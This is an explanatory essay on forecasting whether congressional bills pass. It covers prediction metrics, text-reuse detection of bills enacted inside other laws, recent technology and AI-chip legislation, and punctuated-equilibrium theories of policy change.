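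Accuracy, the share of a model's predictions that are right, is a misleading score when the outcome is rare. If 300 of 10,000 bills pass, someone who always predicts failure is 97% accurate but identifies none of the bills that pass. Suppose a model instead picks out 1,000 bills, and 240 of them pass. It is wrong about 760 of the bills it picked and 60 of those it didn't, so its accuracy is only 91.8%. It is still far more useful, because a bill it picks has a 24% chance of passing, compared with about 0.7% for any other bill.

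Precision and recall capture this difference. Precision is the share of the model's picks that succeed, which is 24% in the example. Recall is the share of all successful bills that the model picks, which is 80%. The counts that Yano and colleagues report give these results for survival in committee:

| Model | Bills picked | Correct picks | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
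| Always predict failure | 0 | 0 | 87.4% | none | 0% |
| Sponsor and other basic facts | 188 | 119 | 88.2% | 63% | 14% |
| Basic facts and text | 434 | 314 | 90.4% | 72% | 38% |

Adding the text improved accuracy by only about two points, but it more than doubled the number of surviving bills the model found. The model still missed 514 of the 828 survivors. Even bills that leave committee often fail to become law. Thomas and Grofman note that only 37% of the bills that passed committee in 1981 and 1982 were enacted.

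Forecasting a single bill also requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about one in ten of the bills given a 10% chance pass. The Brier score tests both calibration and how well the forecasts separate bills that pass from bills that fail. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for a bill that passes and 0 for one that fails, so lower scores are better. In the example of 300 passing bills, giving every bill a 3% chance scores 0.0291, and a model that scores higher is less useful than the base rate.

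The words that helped the model predict outcomes are of little use as drafting advice. "Designate" and "located" predicted survival because they appear in bills that name buildings, while "require" and "prohibit" predicted failure. A bill that regulates technology companies can hardly avoid requiring or prohibiting something, and using a synonym wouldn't change the committee's opinion of it. Yano and colleagues also estimated how committee members would vote, based on their past votes on bills with similar wording. Estimating the chair's vote alone improved the predictions slightly more than estimating the whole committee's votes.

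John Nay's *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (2017) predicts whether bills become law. Word vectors represent words as lists of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways, such as "car" and "vehicle". Nay trained models on past Congresses and tested them on the next, up to the one that ended in January 2015. Facts about the sponsor and setting predicted enactment better than the bill's text when the models used only information available at introduction, but the text predicted better when they used the latest version of each bill. Using both always gave the best predictions.

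A bill's latest version can contain signs of its progress, such as committee amendments. A model given those signs has an easier task than someone judging a bill on the day it is reintroduced.

### An industry that wanted a law

Most of this research concerns bills in general, but the GENIUS Act of 2025 shows how the same factors worked for a technology bill whose main industry wanted it to pass. The act regulates stablecoins, which are tokens that their issuers promise to exchange for a fixed amount of a currency, usually one dollar. It requires issuers to hold a dollar of safe assets for every dollar of tokens and to publish monthly reports on their reserves. Issuers wanted federal rules to make stablecoins more respectable to banks and customers, and partly because they disliked needing licences from many states.

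Several earlier attempts had failed. In 2020 Representative Rashida Tlaib introduced a bill that would have made issuers get bank charters, which the industry opposed. Senators Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, included stablecoins in a broad cryptocurrency bill in 2022 and tried again in 2023. The most promising House attempt was the Clarity for Payment Stablecoins Act, sponsored by Patrick McHenry, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee. The committee approved it 34 to 16 in July 2023, but the full House never voted on it. McHenry and the committee's senior Democrat, Maxine Waters, couldn't agree on how much power state regulators should have over issuers. Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, was also sceptical of the industry.

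Congress remained deadlocked on cryptocurrency legislation after two large failures in 2022. TerraUSD, a stablecoin without conventional reserves, collapsed in May and wiped out tens of billions of dollars. In November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt with about $8 billion of customers' money missing. The leaders of both parties on the Senate Agriculture Committee had sponsored a bill to regulate trading in digital commodities, and FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been lobbying for it. FTX's bankruptcy made his support a liability, and the bill expired at the end of that Congress.

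Fairshake, a political fund financed mainly by cryptocurrency companies and investors, and its affiliates then spent more than $130 million on the 2024 congressional races. They used about $40 million of that to oppose Brown, who lost. Republicans won the Senate, and Tim Scott, who supported stablecoin legislation, became chair of the banking committee. The new president, Donald Trump, also wanted a bill.

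Senator Bill Hagerty, a Republican on the banking committee, introduced the GENIUS Act in February 2025 with Scott, Lummis and Gillibrand as cosponsors. The bill therefore had a majority-party sponsor on the committee that handled it, the support of the chair and a Democratic cosponsor. The committee approved it 18 to 6 in March, with five Democrats in favour.

Even so, it nearly stalled on the Senate floor. On May 8 a motion to begin debate got 48 votes, 12 short of the 60 it needed, after Democrats who had been open to the bill asked for stronger protections against money laundering and foreign issuers. Negotiators changed the text, and the Senate passed it 68 to 30 on June 17. The House passed it 308 to 122 on July 17, with 102 Democrats voting for it, and Trump signed it the next day.

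Republicans won 53 Senate seats. If Brown had kept the Ohio seat, they would still have had 52, and Scott would still have become chair, so the results don't support the conclusion that the industry bought the law by removing Brown. The spending may instead have made other Democrats afraid of being the next target. That would help explain the Democratic votes for the law, although some Democrats had favoured stablecoin rules for years. The industry's support alone can't explain why Congress acted in 2025, because the industry also wanted a law in 2023, when McHenry's bill failed.

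### Do groups back bills that would pass anyway?

Groups may support a bill because it already looks likely to pass. If so, a broad coalition would help forecast a bill's chances, but building one wouldn't improve them. LaPira's *In Pursuit of the Agenda* linked 1,600 lobbyists' careers to the progress of bills and found some evidence that groups send lobbyists with government experience to work on bills that party leaders have already made a priority.

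Members could also be cosponsoring bills they already expect to pass. Thomas and Grofman counted only the cosponsors listed when a bill was introduced, so their results can't come from members signing on after a committee had started work. Those early cosponsors might still have guessed which bills would advance.

Lorenz's results are harder to explain by groups backing bills they already expected to pass. If that were the explanation, successful bills should attract large coalitions and generous donors as well as diverse coalitions, but in Lorenz's data only diversity was associated with committee attention. However, a bill that helps many kinds of people will attract many kinds of groups and may also be easier to pass for that reason, so comparing coalitions can't fully separate the groups' influence from the bill's appeal.

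This hardly matters to a forecaster, as long as the support was visible when the forecast was made, but it matters a lot to a sponsor deciding what to do. Recruiting a hospital association, a union and a business group to endorse an unchanged bill may do little. Changing the bill until all three want it is more likely to help, because it also changes what legislators are asked to vote for.

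## How often do stalled bills pass inside other laws?

About half of the bills that become law do so inside another bill, and this route became more common between 2017 and early 2023. Sponsors often turn to it when a bill has a willing committee chair and a broad coalition but can't get time on the floor. They try to add their text to a must-pass bill, one that Congress is under strong pressure to enact, usually a government funding bill or the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy each year. There is no separate figure for stalled bills, but several technology proposals became law this way after earlier versions had failed. In December 2026, Congress was close to enacting three bills on AI chips by the same route.

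### Finding a bill's text in another law

Official records don't reliably show which bills contributed to a law. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, listed 13 bills as related to the 2010 health care law. *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2014) found that five of the 13 contributed nothing to it. Two of those five were about military mortgages, as was the bill whose number the law took over.

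To find the real sources, they used text reuse, a method that works much like plagiarism software. They compared the law with bills published earlier in the same Congress, using a collection of 28,891 versions of 11,081 bills.

They first split every bill into sections, because federal drafting rules say each section should contain, as nearly as possible, a single proposal. This produced 119,704 different sections and about 7.2 billion possible pairs. A quick filter discarded pairs with little wording in common, leaving about 1.6 million to examine closely.

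The next step was to align the two texts in each pair. The team used the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists developed to compare genetic sequences. It starts from a run of ten identical words and extends the match outwards. Each matching character raises the score, each mismatch or gap lowers it, and the match ends when the mismatches become too numerous. In its general form, the algorithm fills in a grid of scores:

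*H*(*i*, *j*) = max{0, *H*(*i*−1, *j*−1) + *s*, *H*(*i*−1, *j*) − *g*, *H*(*i*, *j*−1) − *g*}

*H*(*i*, *j*) is the best score for any matching passage that ends at character *i* of one section and character *j* of the other. The value *s* is positive if those two characters match and negative if they don't, and *g* is the penalty for skipping a character. The zero lets a new match begin anywhere, so unrelated text elsewhere in the section doesn't lower the match's score.

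Suppose each matching character adds one point and each skipped character subtracts one. "An employer shall provide reasonable break time" has 47 characters, including spaces. If another text is identical except that it says "a reasonable break time", the algorithm skips the two extra characters and scores the pair 45, whereas a search for exact copies would miss it.

A match in the health care law shows why it helps to score passages rather than whole sections. Senator Jeff Merkley's S. 1244, which would have required employers to give nursing mothers time and a private place to express milk, never left committee. Much of its language is in the law, but the matching passages make up only 59% of one section and 55% of the other, so a comparison of the full sections could have rated them as quite different.

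A high score does not guarantee a meaningful match, so the researchers needed a threshold. They read 3,400 of the higher-scoring matches and judged whether each pair shared a policy idea, which they defined as legal text giving someone a power or a duty. About 16% did. Many of the others were boilerplate, meaning standard provisions that set up a commission, order a report or authorise funding. The team trained one model to recognise boilerplate and a second to predict from the score whether the remaining pairs shared an idea. The best threshold was 1,046, which captured 97.3% of the true matches, but only 65% of the pairs selected were correct.

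Most of the false matches were boilerplate that the first model had missed, so the researchers labelled another 2,000 high-scoring matches by hand to improve the filter. They also required a match to contain "shall", "may", "must" or "is amended", since nearly every real policy idea in their sample contained one of these.

With these filters, 312 of the health care law's 432 substantive sections matched text in 204 earlier bills. Only four of those bills became law on their own. No Republican voted for the health care law, yet Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of the matching bills, including Senator Charles Grassley's bill on nursing home transparency.

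Matching text doesn't prove that one bill was copied from the other, because both may have come from the same advocacy group's draft. The method also misses ideas that someone rewrote from scratch. The comparison covered only one Congress, which is a more serious limitation for studying stalled bills. Representative Carolyn Maloney sponsored the House version of the nursing mothers bill, and Wilkerson and colleagues note that her efforts on the subject went back several Congresses, but the data cover only the last of them.

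### How common hitchhikers are

Casas, Denny and Wilkerson estimate that half of the bills that become law do so inside other laws. Their estimate covers two decades and counts only complete bills, so including partly absorbed bills would raise it. If the same proportion held in the 118th Congress, about 274 bills passed inside other laws, matching the number of public laws. The share of bills that became law would then be about 3.4% instead of 1.7%, which is still low.

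In a LegBranch article, Casas, Denny and Wilkerson report that counting hitchhikers, the bills enacted inside other laws, doubles the number of members who sponsored at least one bill that became law. The additional members are more likely to belong to the minority party and less likely to be leaders. Having a minority-party sponsor is therefore less of a disadvantage than it appears when only bills enacted on their own are counted. More Senate bills become law inside House bills than on their own, partly because the Constitution requires revenue bills to start in the House.

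Volden and Wiseman provide the best evidence of a trend. They traced what happened to the roughly 550 Senate bills per Congress that got past committee:

| What happened to the bill | 115th Congress (2017–19) | 116th Congress (2019–21) | 117th Congress (2021–23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became a separate law | 24% | 21% | 29% |
| Became law inside another bill | 7% | 10% | 18% |
| Passed the Senate but did not become law | 20% | 25% | 16% |
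| Died in the Senate | 49% | 44% | 37% |

The number of bills in this group that became law inside another bill rose from 36 in the 115th Congress to 102 in the 117th. Their share of all the bills in the group that became law rose from a little under a quarter to nearly two fifths. One party controlled the House, Senate and presidency in both Congresses, so the increase isn't simply a result of moving from divided to unified government. Three Congresses are too few to show whether the increase will last.

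The two-fifths share is lower than the half that Casas, Denny and Wilkerson found, even though it comes from a more recent period. One likely reason is that Volden and Wiseman's table leaves out Senate bills that never got past committee. Leaders can copy the text of such a bill into a larger one, as they did with Merkley's bill.

The increase was smaller for bills that had already passed the House. Of those that reached the Senate, 28% became separate laws in each Congress, while the share that became law inside another bill rose from 7% to 12%. The number of House-passed bills that got through a Senate committee and then died on the floor fell from 54 to 24. Volden and Wiseman add that many of these bills became law in later Congresses, though they don't say how many. This is one of the few findings about bills that stalled and came back, and it suggests that a bill that dies this late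 has a decent chance of becoming law later.

### Four proposals and the bills that carried them

The CLOUD Act of 2018 settled whether an American warrant covers emails stored in another country. Microsoft had refused to hand over messages held in Ireland, and an appeals court sided with the company in 2016. Senator Orrin Hatch and several colleagues had been trying to pass a new rule since 2014, first through the LEADS Act and then through the International Communications Privacy Act. They introduced each bill twice, but neither passed. Hatch introduced the CLOUD Act in February 2018, the same month the Supreme Court heard Microsoft's case. The act required American providers to produce data wherever they stored it and allowed agreements with foreign governments that wanted data from American companies.

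No committee voted on the CLOUD Act. Congressional leaders put it in a 2,232-page funding bill, the House voted the day after they released the text, and President Trump signed it on March 23, 2018. The Justice Department wanted the law, and so did Microsoft, Apple, Google and Facebook. Whether it counts as a stalled bill that finally passed is debatable, because it addressed the same problem as the earlier bills but put looser limits on American authorities' access to foreigners' data.

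The National AI Initiative Act passed as part of the defense authorization bill for fiscal 2021. An earlier bill to create a federal advisory committee on AI had died when the 115th Congress ended, and members filed several bills for a national AI research programme in 2019. In March 2020 the chair of the House Science Committee, Eddie Bernice Johnson, and its senior Republican, Frank Lucas, introduced a version that included both ideas. It became law on January 1, 2021, when Congress overrode Trump's veto of the defense bill. Trump had objected partly because the defense bill did not repeal Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for their users' posts.

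The AI act mostly organised federal research and called for a standards agency to write voluntary guidance. It put no significant duties on companies, so its passage is weak evidence of how a bill regulating them would fare.

Two laws restricted TikTok. One was Senator Josh Hawley's bill to ban the app from federal devices, which passed the Senate in 2020 but died in the House. It passed the Senate again in December 2022 and became law that month inside a funding bill. Bills aimed at TikTok's general use in the United States, including one that Senator Marco Rubio introduced in 2022 and again in 2023, made no progress.

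In March 2024 the House voted 352 to 65 to make TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, sell the app or lose access to American app stores. The Senate didn't take the bill up. House leaders then added a revised version to a package that included $95 billion of aid, mainly for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. The revised version gave ByteDance about nine months to sell instead of six, with a possible three-month extension. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for the bill, had asked for more time for a sale and supported the new version. Senators who wanted the aid would have had to delay it to remove the TikTok provisions. President Biden signed the package on April 24.

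The mental health parity bill of 2008 became the vehicle for the bank rescue, rather than being added to another bill. On September 29 the House rejected the rescue by 228 votes to 205. Senate leaders wanted the Senate to vote first on a new version, but it contained tax provisions, so they needed a bill that had started in the House. They replaced the text of H.R. 1424, the House's parity bill, with the rescue, a set of tax breaks and the negotiated parity compromise. The Senate passed it on October 1, and the House passed it two days later.

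H.R. 1424 appears in official records as a separate law sponsored by Patrick Kennedy, a backbencher with a long-standing interest in mental health. The entry doesn't show that it passed because of a bank panic, which supporters of mental health parity could not have planned for.

All four proposals had powerful support or little organised opposition by the time sponsors attached them to another bill. People also remember these cases because they succeeded, so a fair estimate of how much attachment helps would need a list of every proposal whose sponsors tried it, including those that failed. Several cybersecurity laws that followed attacks also passed inside other bills, but repeated attempts in 2025 to attach a federal override of state AI laws failed.

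### Who decides what stays in

A stalled bill attached to a must-pass bill does not need its own floor vote, but it still needs permission to be included. In the Senate, the members managing the defense bill usually collect amendments that few people oppose into a single package, called the manager's amendment. Axios' *The tech provisions in the Senate NDAA amendment package* (2024) describes one with 93 amendments, including a proposal from the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, for a centre on AI-enabled weapons.

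The leaders of the armed services committees then negotiate a single text from the House and Senate defense bills. For a provision outside their field, they normally consult the committee that would have handled it as a separate bill, and that committee's chair can often get the provision removed. The chambers then vote on the whole package, and members usually have no realistic chance to restore what the negotiators took out.

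The GAIN AI Act reached the final negotiations over the annual defense bill in 2025. It would have made chip companies fill American orders before selling advanced AI chips to China and certain other countries. The measure was in the defense bill's manager's package of noncontroversial amendments, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025), and the Senate passed the bill 77 to 20 in October (LegiScan, *US SB2296*). But the chipmaker Nvidia lobbied against the measure with the White House's support, and the technology news site MeriTalk reported in December that negotiators had left it out.

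The Senate's 77 to 20 vote was on a defense bill that included a provision on chip exports. Most senators were voting for the bill as a whole, so they lost little when the provision was removed. A separate vote on the provision would have been better evidence of support for it.

Proposals on American investment in sensitive Chinese technology were dropped from two larger bills before one was included in a third. In July 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 to add a reporting requirement for such investment to the defense bill, but House negotiators rejected it. Leaders dropped another version from a funding bill in December 2024. A year later, the final defense bill included a measure on the same subject, Senator John Cornyn's FIGHT China Act, along with banking committee chair Tim Scott's bill on foreign land purchases near military bases. The Senate Banking Committee's *Chairman Scott Celebrates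 Key Banking Committee National Security Wins* (2025) lists both among the committee's priorities. By then, the investment proposal had the support of Scott, whose committee was responsible for it.

### AI chips in the 2027 defense bill

The defense bill for fiscal 2027 shows the same process while it is still under way. It may carry three bills that would restrict China's access to advanced chips:

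- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China and other "countries of concern" for a fixed period. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to detect whether exported AI chips have ended up somewhere they shouldn't.
- The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to limit sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

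The three measures have the kind of sponsors that research on committees suggests would help them. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, lists Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the banking committee's senior Democrat, as the lead sponsors of the Senate's AI OVERWATCH Act, with two more senators from each party. In July 2026 the manager's amendment to the Senate defense bill included all three measures, according to a news report that Banks's office reposted as *Tech* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved versions of each with bipartisan support.

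Much of the technology industry opposed all three bills, as did China's embassy, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The administration had not taken a public position by mid-July. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), a statement from Senator Jim Banks's office, presented the bill as a way to put Trump's own export restrictions into law, which made it harder for the White House to treat it as a rebuke. In November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, opposed further limits on older Nvidia chips, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). His position is compatible with a ban on newer chips, but less so with giving Congress a say over the others.

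On December 3, Tim Scott signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. This is a much stronger position than the GAIN AI Act had a year earlier, when it had passed the Senate but the administration still wanted it removed.

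The sponsors have weakened the bills to get this far. The July version of the AI OVERWATCH Act cut the ban on chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell from two years to 18 months. Faisal reports that negotiators also softened the MATCH Act. An earlier version would have stopped foreign companies such as the Dutch firm ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the new one would allow this with American permission. Allies would have 150 days to align their own controls with American ones.

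The Chip Security Act also changed after it was introduced in May 2025. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require exported chips to have a means of verifying their location. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House committee approved in March 2026, which allows a year and lets the department choose on-site audits instead. Rehman, who has no legal training, suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. The criticism of the audits rests instead on the bill's text, which calls for "periodic" inspections, so an owner who knows when inspectors are coming could hide that chips were missing or diverted.

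Whether these changes matter depends on each bill's purpose. Shortening a ban to 18 months keeps it in place, although Congress would have to renew it sooner. Replacing a ban on servicing with a permit system lets the administration in office decide whether to allow servicing. A text-matching program might find most of the original wording in both cases and count both as successes.

By December 4 negotiators had not released the final text, though Faisal reported that they might do so within days. In July, Senate Democrats voted against opening debate on their chamber's version of the larger bill because of its cost and the war with Iran. The House passed its version 216 to 212, largely along party lines, as Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. According to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026), the House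 version also contains the SAVE America Act, which would require people to prove their citizenship when they register to vote. Most Democrats oppose that act, and the final bill will probably need some of their votes to pass the Senate.

Congress has passed a defense authorization every year for more than half a century, so negotiators will most likely remove any provision that would keep it from passing. If the chip measures survive, they will become law in the same Congress that first considered them and so won't count as stalled bills. If negotiators drop them, or the defense bill fails, their sponsors will have to file them again in January.

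## Why does policy stay fixed for years and then change quickly?

Must-pass bills give sponsors a chance every year to attach a stalled proposal, but leaders may refuse for a decade and then agree within weeks. The best-known explanation is punctuated equilibrium, the theory that policy barely changes for long periods and then changes sharply. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991) outlined the theory for a book on eight issues, including nuclear power, smoking and car safety. The theory helps explain why a bill can pass after years without progress, but it is much less useful for predicting when.

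### How a small group keeps control of an issue

Nobody in Congress can follow every issue. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) describes how governments cope by dividing the work. Committees, agencies and the interest groups that deal with them handle thousands of issues at the same time, mostly out of public view, and usually make small adjustments. Party leaders and the president can take up only a few issues at once. Large changes tend to come after an issue has reached these leaders, although many issues that reach them still produce no change.

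A policy monopoly is a small group of officials, legislators and interest groups that controls an issue. It depends on rules that limit who takes part, and on a favourable public image that makes outsiders content to leave the issue alone. According to Cairney's *Punctuated Equilibrium* (2011), members protect that image by presenting the problem as already solved, dull, or too technical for anyone without training. Members who lose an argument also tend to keep quiet about it, because bringing in outsiders would reduce their influence.

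While a monopoly holds, pressure for change meets resistance that restores the old policy, as a thermostat restores a room's temperature. Baumgartner and Jones call this negative feedback in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*. In positive feedback, one change makes the next more likely. For example, news coverage leads to a hearing, which leads to more coverage.

Federal crime policy changed this way in the late 1960s. According to Baumgartner and colleagues, press coverage of crime, congressional hearings and the share of Americans who called crime the country's most important problem all rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The three measures of attention then diverged.

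### How the nuclear industry lost its protection

Nuclear power is the theory's classic example. In 1946 Congress put atomic energy under civilian control and created two powerful bodies. The Atomic Energy Commission ran the programme and later both promoted and regulated private nuclear plants. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with members from both chambers, oversaw the commission and handled atomic legislation. In 1951 the Senate let three members of the joint committee sit on its appropriations committee for atomic matters, according to Power Magazine.

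The two bodies both wanted more reactors, and they made many basic decisions in private. They faced little public opposition. Baumgartner and Jones write that in 1955 Americans believed nuclear electricity would be "too cheap to meter".

The industry's growth helped to end this arrangement. Utilities ordered large numbers of reactors in the late 1960s, just as concern about the environment was rising, and many more communities faced having a reactor nearby. Opponents who had no hope of persuading the Joint Committee instead challenged plants at licensing hearings and in court. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission was not reviewing environmental effects properly. State and local politicians also built careers on opposing nearby plants (*Uranium Triangle*, 2022).

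Baumgartner and Jones use "venue" to mean a body that can make binding decisions on an issue. In their account, a new venue and a new image reinforce each other. A court hearing an environmental case had to consider risks that the Joint Committee could ignore. Lawsuits and hearings then drew attention to those risks, which gave more politicians a reason to get involved.

Congress split the commission in two in 1974, on the grounds that promoting reactors compromised its judgement of their safety. In 1977 it abolished the Joint Committee and divided its work among other committees that were less friendly to the industry. The accident at Three Mile Island came two years later, so it can't have caused the monopoly's collapse.

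Economic problems contributed to the industry's decline, along with image and venue. Orders for reactors fell sharply in the mid-1970s, partly because electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected and construction costs kept rising. Opposition added to those costs through delays and stricter rules, so the two explanations are hard to separate. *Nuclear Energy* (2006) applied the theory to Britain's nuclear industry and found some support for it, but also weaknesses.

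A bill's sponsor can try changing venues within Congress. Committees' responsibilities overlap, so rewriting a consumer protection bill around national security may send it to a different chair. This could help a lot, because a chair's support greatly improves a bill's chances. It can also backfire. Baumgartner and colleagues describe how immigrant rights groups in Europe won cases in national courts, but their opponents then took the issue to the European Union and weakened those victories.

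### Why change comes in bursts

Even without a monopoly, legislators who want a change have to agree on a text and get it past everyone who can block it. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, call the difficulty of doing this "institutional friction". They compare it to the friction between plates of the earth's crust, which stick while pressure builds and then slip suddenly in an earthquake.

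Social Security, the federal pension programme, is an example. Congress made major amendments to it in 1939, and calls for further expansion began almost immediately. Presidents Roosevelt and Truman supported expansion, members introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone, and committees in both chambers approved legislation. But for a decade, Congress enacted only two very minor changes. Then in 1950, five Congresses after the 1939 amendments, it raised benefits by 77% and covered far more people. Spending had grown by 3% in the previous fiscal year, and it grew by 25% and 37% in the next two.

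Jones and colleagues start with a simple model. If acting cost nothing, policy would respond in proportion to each signal that something needed to change:

*R* = *βS*

Here *S* is the strength of the signal, *R* is the change in policy, and *β* is the benefit of responding. If obstacles to acting reduce that change by *C*, then *R* = *βS* − *C*, and policy stays fixed until *βS* is larger than *C*.

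In the comparison with earthquakes, pressure builds up over time, but this equation does not include pressure from earlier years. Suppose pressure for change grows by one unit a year and carries over until Congress acts. Without friction, policy would change by one unit every year. If Congress acts only when the pressure reaches 20 units, policy stays the same for 19 years and then changes by 20 units.

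Kurtosis measures how far a set of changes is made up of many tiny ones and a few huge ones. For *n* yearly changes *x* with a mean of *μ*, the formula is:

*k* = [Σ(*x* − *μ*)⁴ / *n*] / [Σ(*x* − *μ*)² / *n*]²

The fourth power gives extreme years far more weight than ordinary ones. In the example, the mean is 1, so each of the 19 quiet years is 1 below it and the last year is 19 above it. The top of the fraction is (19 × 1 + 19⁴) / 20, or 6,517. The variance is (19 × 1 + 19²) / 20, or 19, and its square is 361. Dividing 6,517 by 361 gives a kurtosis of about 18.

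A normal distribution, the bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3. If policy had changed by two units every other year and not at all in the years between, the total change over 20 years would have been the same, but the kurtosis would have been 1.

Jones and colleagues sorted laws, hearings, executive orders and news stories by topic, then measured how much the number on each topic changed each year. For budgets, they measured the change in the amount of money. Because a few extreme years can dominate kurtosis, they also estimated a slope for how quickly changes become rarer as they get larger. A flatter slope means that large jumps are relatively more common.

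| Type of activity | Kurtosis | Slope for increases |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional budget authority | 85.3 | not comparable |
| Laws | 23.8 | 0.45 |
| Executive orders | 9.8 | 0.51 |
| House hearings | 29.3 | 0.58 |
| Senate hearings | 28.4 | 0.65 |
| *New York Times* stories | 10.2 | 0.89 |

If friction causes the bursts, lawmaking should change more unevenly than hearings, because a committee can hold a hearing without the agreement of the other chamber or the president. The slopes fit this prediction, but the kurtosis figures don't. Jones and colleagues trust the slopes more, which are less sensitive to extreme years. The pattern is clearer across broader categories, where average kurtosis was 72 for budgets, 23 for laws, hearings and other policy activity, and 6 for elections, the stock market and newspaper coverage. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) also found that friction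 increased at later stages of policymaking in the United States, Belgium and Denmark.

A more serious limitation of the figures for laws is that they don't measure importance. An increase from two minor laws one year to eight the next counts as 300% growth, while the 1950 expansion of Social Security counts as a single law. The data therefore show that the number of laws on a topic changes in bursts, but not that important policies do. The budget data are better evidence because they measure the size of each change.

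Bursts can also come from bandwagons, in which politicians act because others are acting. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish bandwagons from friction. Walgrave and Vliegenthart, in *Why are policy agendas punctuated*, found that both contributed to bursts in Belgium. If pressure accumulates, a long wait should make change more likely for a stalled bill, but a bandwagon can start at any time.

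### Policy windows and long preparation

The political scientist John Kingdon looked more closely at what happens to proposals before they pass. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on Kingdon's interviews with people who worked on federal health and transport policy. It describes three streams that run largely independently of each other:

- **Problems:** people come to see a situation as something the government should fix.
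- **Proposals:** specialists draft and revise solutions, often long before anyone in power wants them.
- **Politics:** elections, public opinion and interest groups change what politicians are willing to do.

A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a proposal and favorable politics come together. It may open because of a crisis or an election, and it closes when attention shifts or the politics change. Someone has to connect a proposal to the problem before the window closes, which is much easier if the bill is already written.

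Suppose that in any Congress a problem has a one in four chance of getting serious attention, and the politics have an independent one in three chance of being favourable. A bill that is ready then has a one in twelve chance of meeting both conditions in each Congress, and about a 35% chance of meeting them at least once in five Congresses. But if it doesn't meet both in any of the first four, its chance in the fifth is still one in twelve.

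Polsby, in *Political Innovation in America*, examined how eight government initiatives came about and divided them into two types. Acute innovations happen quickly, and officials close to the decision develop the idea and consider few alternatives. Kirkus Reviews lists civilian control of atomic energy as an acute innovation, so the nuclear monopoly began with a fast decision. Incubated innovations take years to develop, and Galston and McElvein note in *Institutional innovation* that they also tend to get caught up in partisan politics during that time.

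Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, took years to become law. Bills for national health insurance failed in the 1940s, and supporters narrowed their aim to people drawing Social Security. Representative Aime Forand introduced a bill to cover their hospital costs in 1957, and legislators proposed versions of the idea in each of the next three Congresses. The Senate passed one in 1964, but negotiators from the two chambers couldn't agree. Democrats won much larger majorities that November, and Medicare became law in 1965, in the fifth Congress counting from Forand's bill.

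Baumgartner and Jones use Medicare as an example of dramatic change. This fits Polsby's account, because the programme changed policy sharply even though the proposal was old. *Study of Policy Development* argues more generally that focusing on dramatic moments of choice hides what happens before and after them.

### What this means for a bill in its fifth Congress

If Baumgartner and Jones are right, a bill's four earlier failures matter less than who controls the issue now. If the same committee is in charge and the industry's public image hasn't changed, the bill will probably fail again. Its prospects are better if a second committee has begun holding hearings or the industry's image has worsened. Under the friction argument, a bill's chances should also improve with time, as long as the underlying problem keeps getting worse.

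In Kingdon's account, a bill's age makes little difference once it is ready, so the latest election and current attention to the problem are better predictors. Polsby's work gives more reason to expect age to help, because supporters can use the time to find allies and a version that more legislators will accept. A sponsor who keeps refiling the same text without doing this work gains little from the delay.

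These predictions are hard to test against each other. González-Aller's finding that repeated bills pass less often seems to contradict the idea that pressure builds up, but selection could produce that result even if each surviving bill's chances were rising. Social Security and Medicare don't settle the question either, because people study them partly because they passed. National health insurance had an even longer history than Medicare, and Congress never enacted it.

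### Can the theory predict the next change?

Baumgartner and colleagues accept that "we cannot foresee the timing or the outcomes of the punctuations". Their statistical evidence can't help predict timing because kurtosis doesn't depend on the order of the years. In the kurtosis example, moving the 20-unit change from the last year to the first leaves the kurtosis at 18. For the same reason, a high kurtosis can't show that pressure built up before the change.

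They argue in their defence that a theory can describe a whole system without predicting each event in it. Seismologists can estimate how often large earthquakes happen even though they can't predict when the next one will happen. Similarly, some area of policy is probably changing sharply at almost any time, but we can't tell which will be next. Baumgartner and colleagues add that a model designed for quiet periods will seem accurate until a sudden change proves it wrong.

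This is a reasonable defence of the theory as an account of government, but it doesn't help much in predicting whether a particular bill will pass. Rising attention may be a useful sign, but in the crime example the press, the public and Congress became more interested at about the same time, so none of the three gave much warning. The theory does give us a reason not to treat ten years without change as proof that the next year will bring none.

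A burst of change may also never come. Givel (2010) cites studies of forest policy in the Pacific Northwest, state tobacco policy and federal car efficiency policy that looked for sudden changes and found none.

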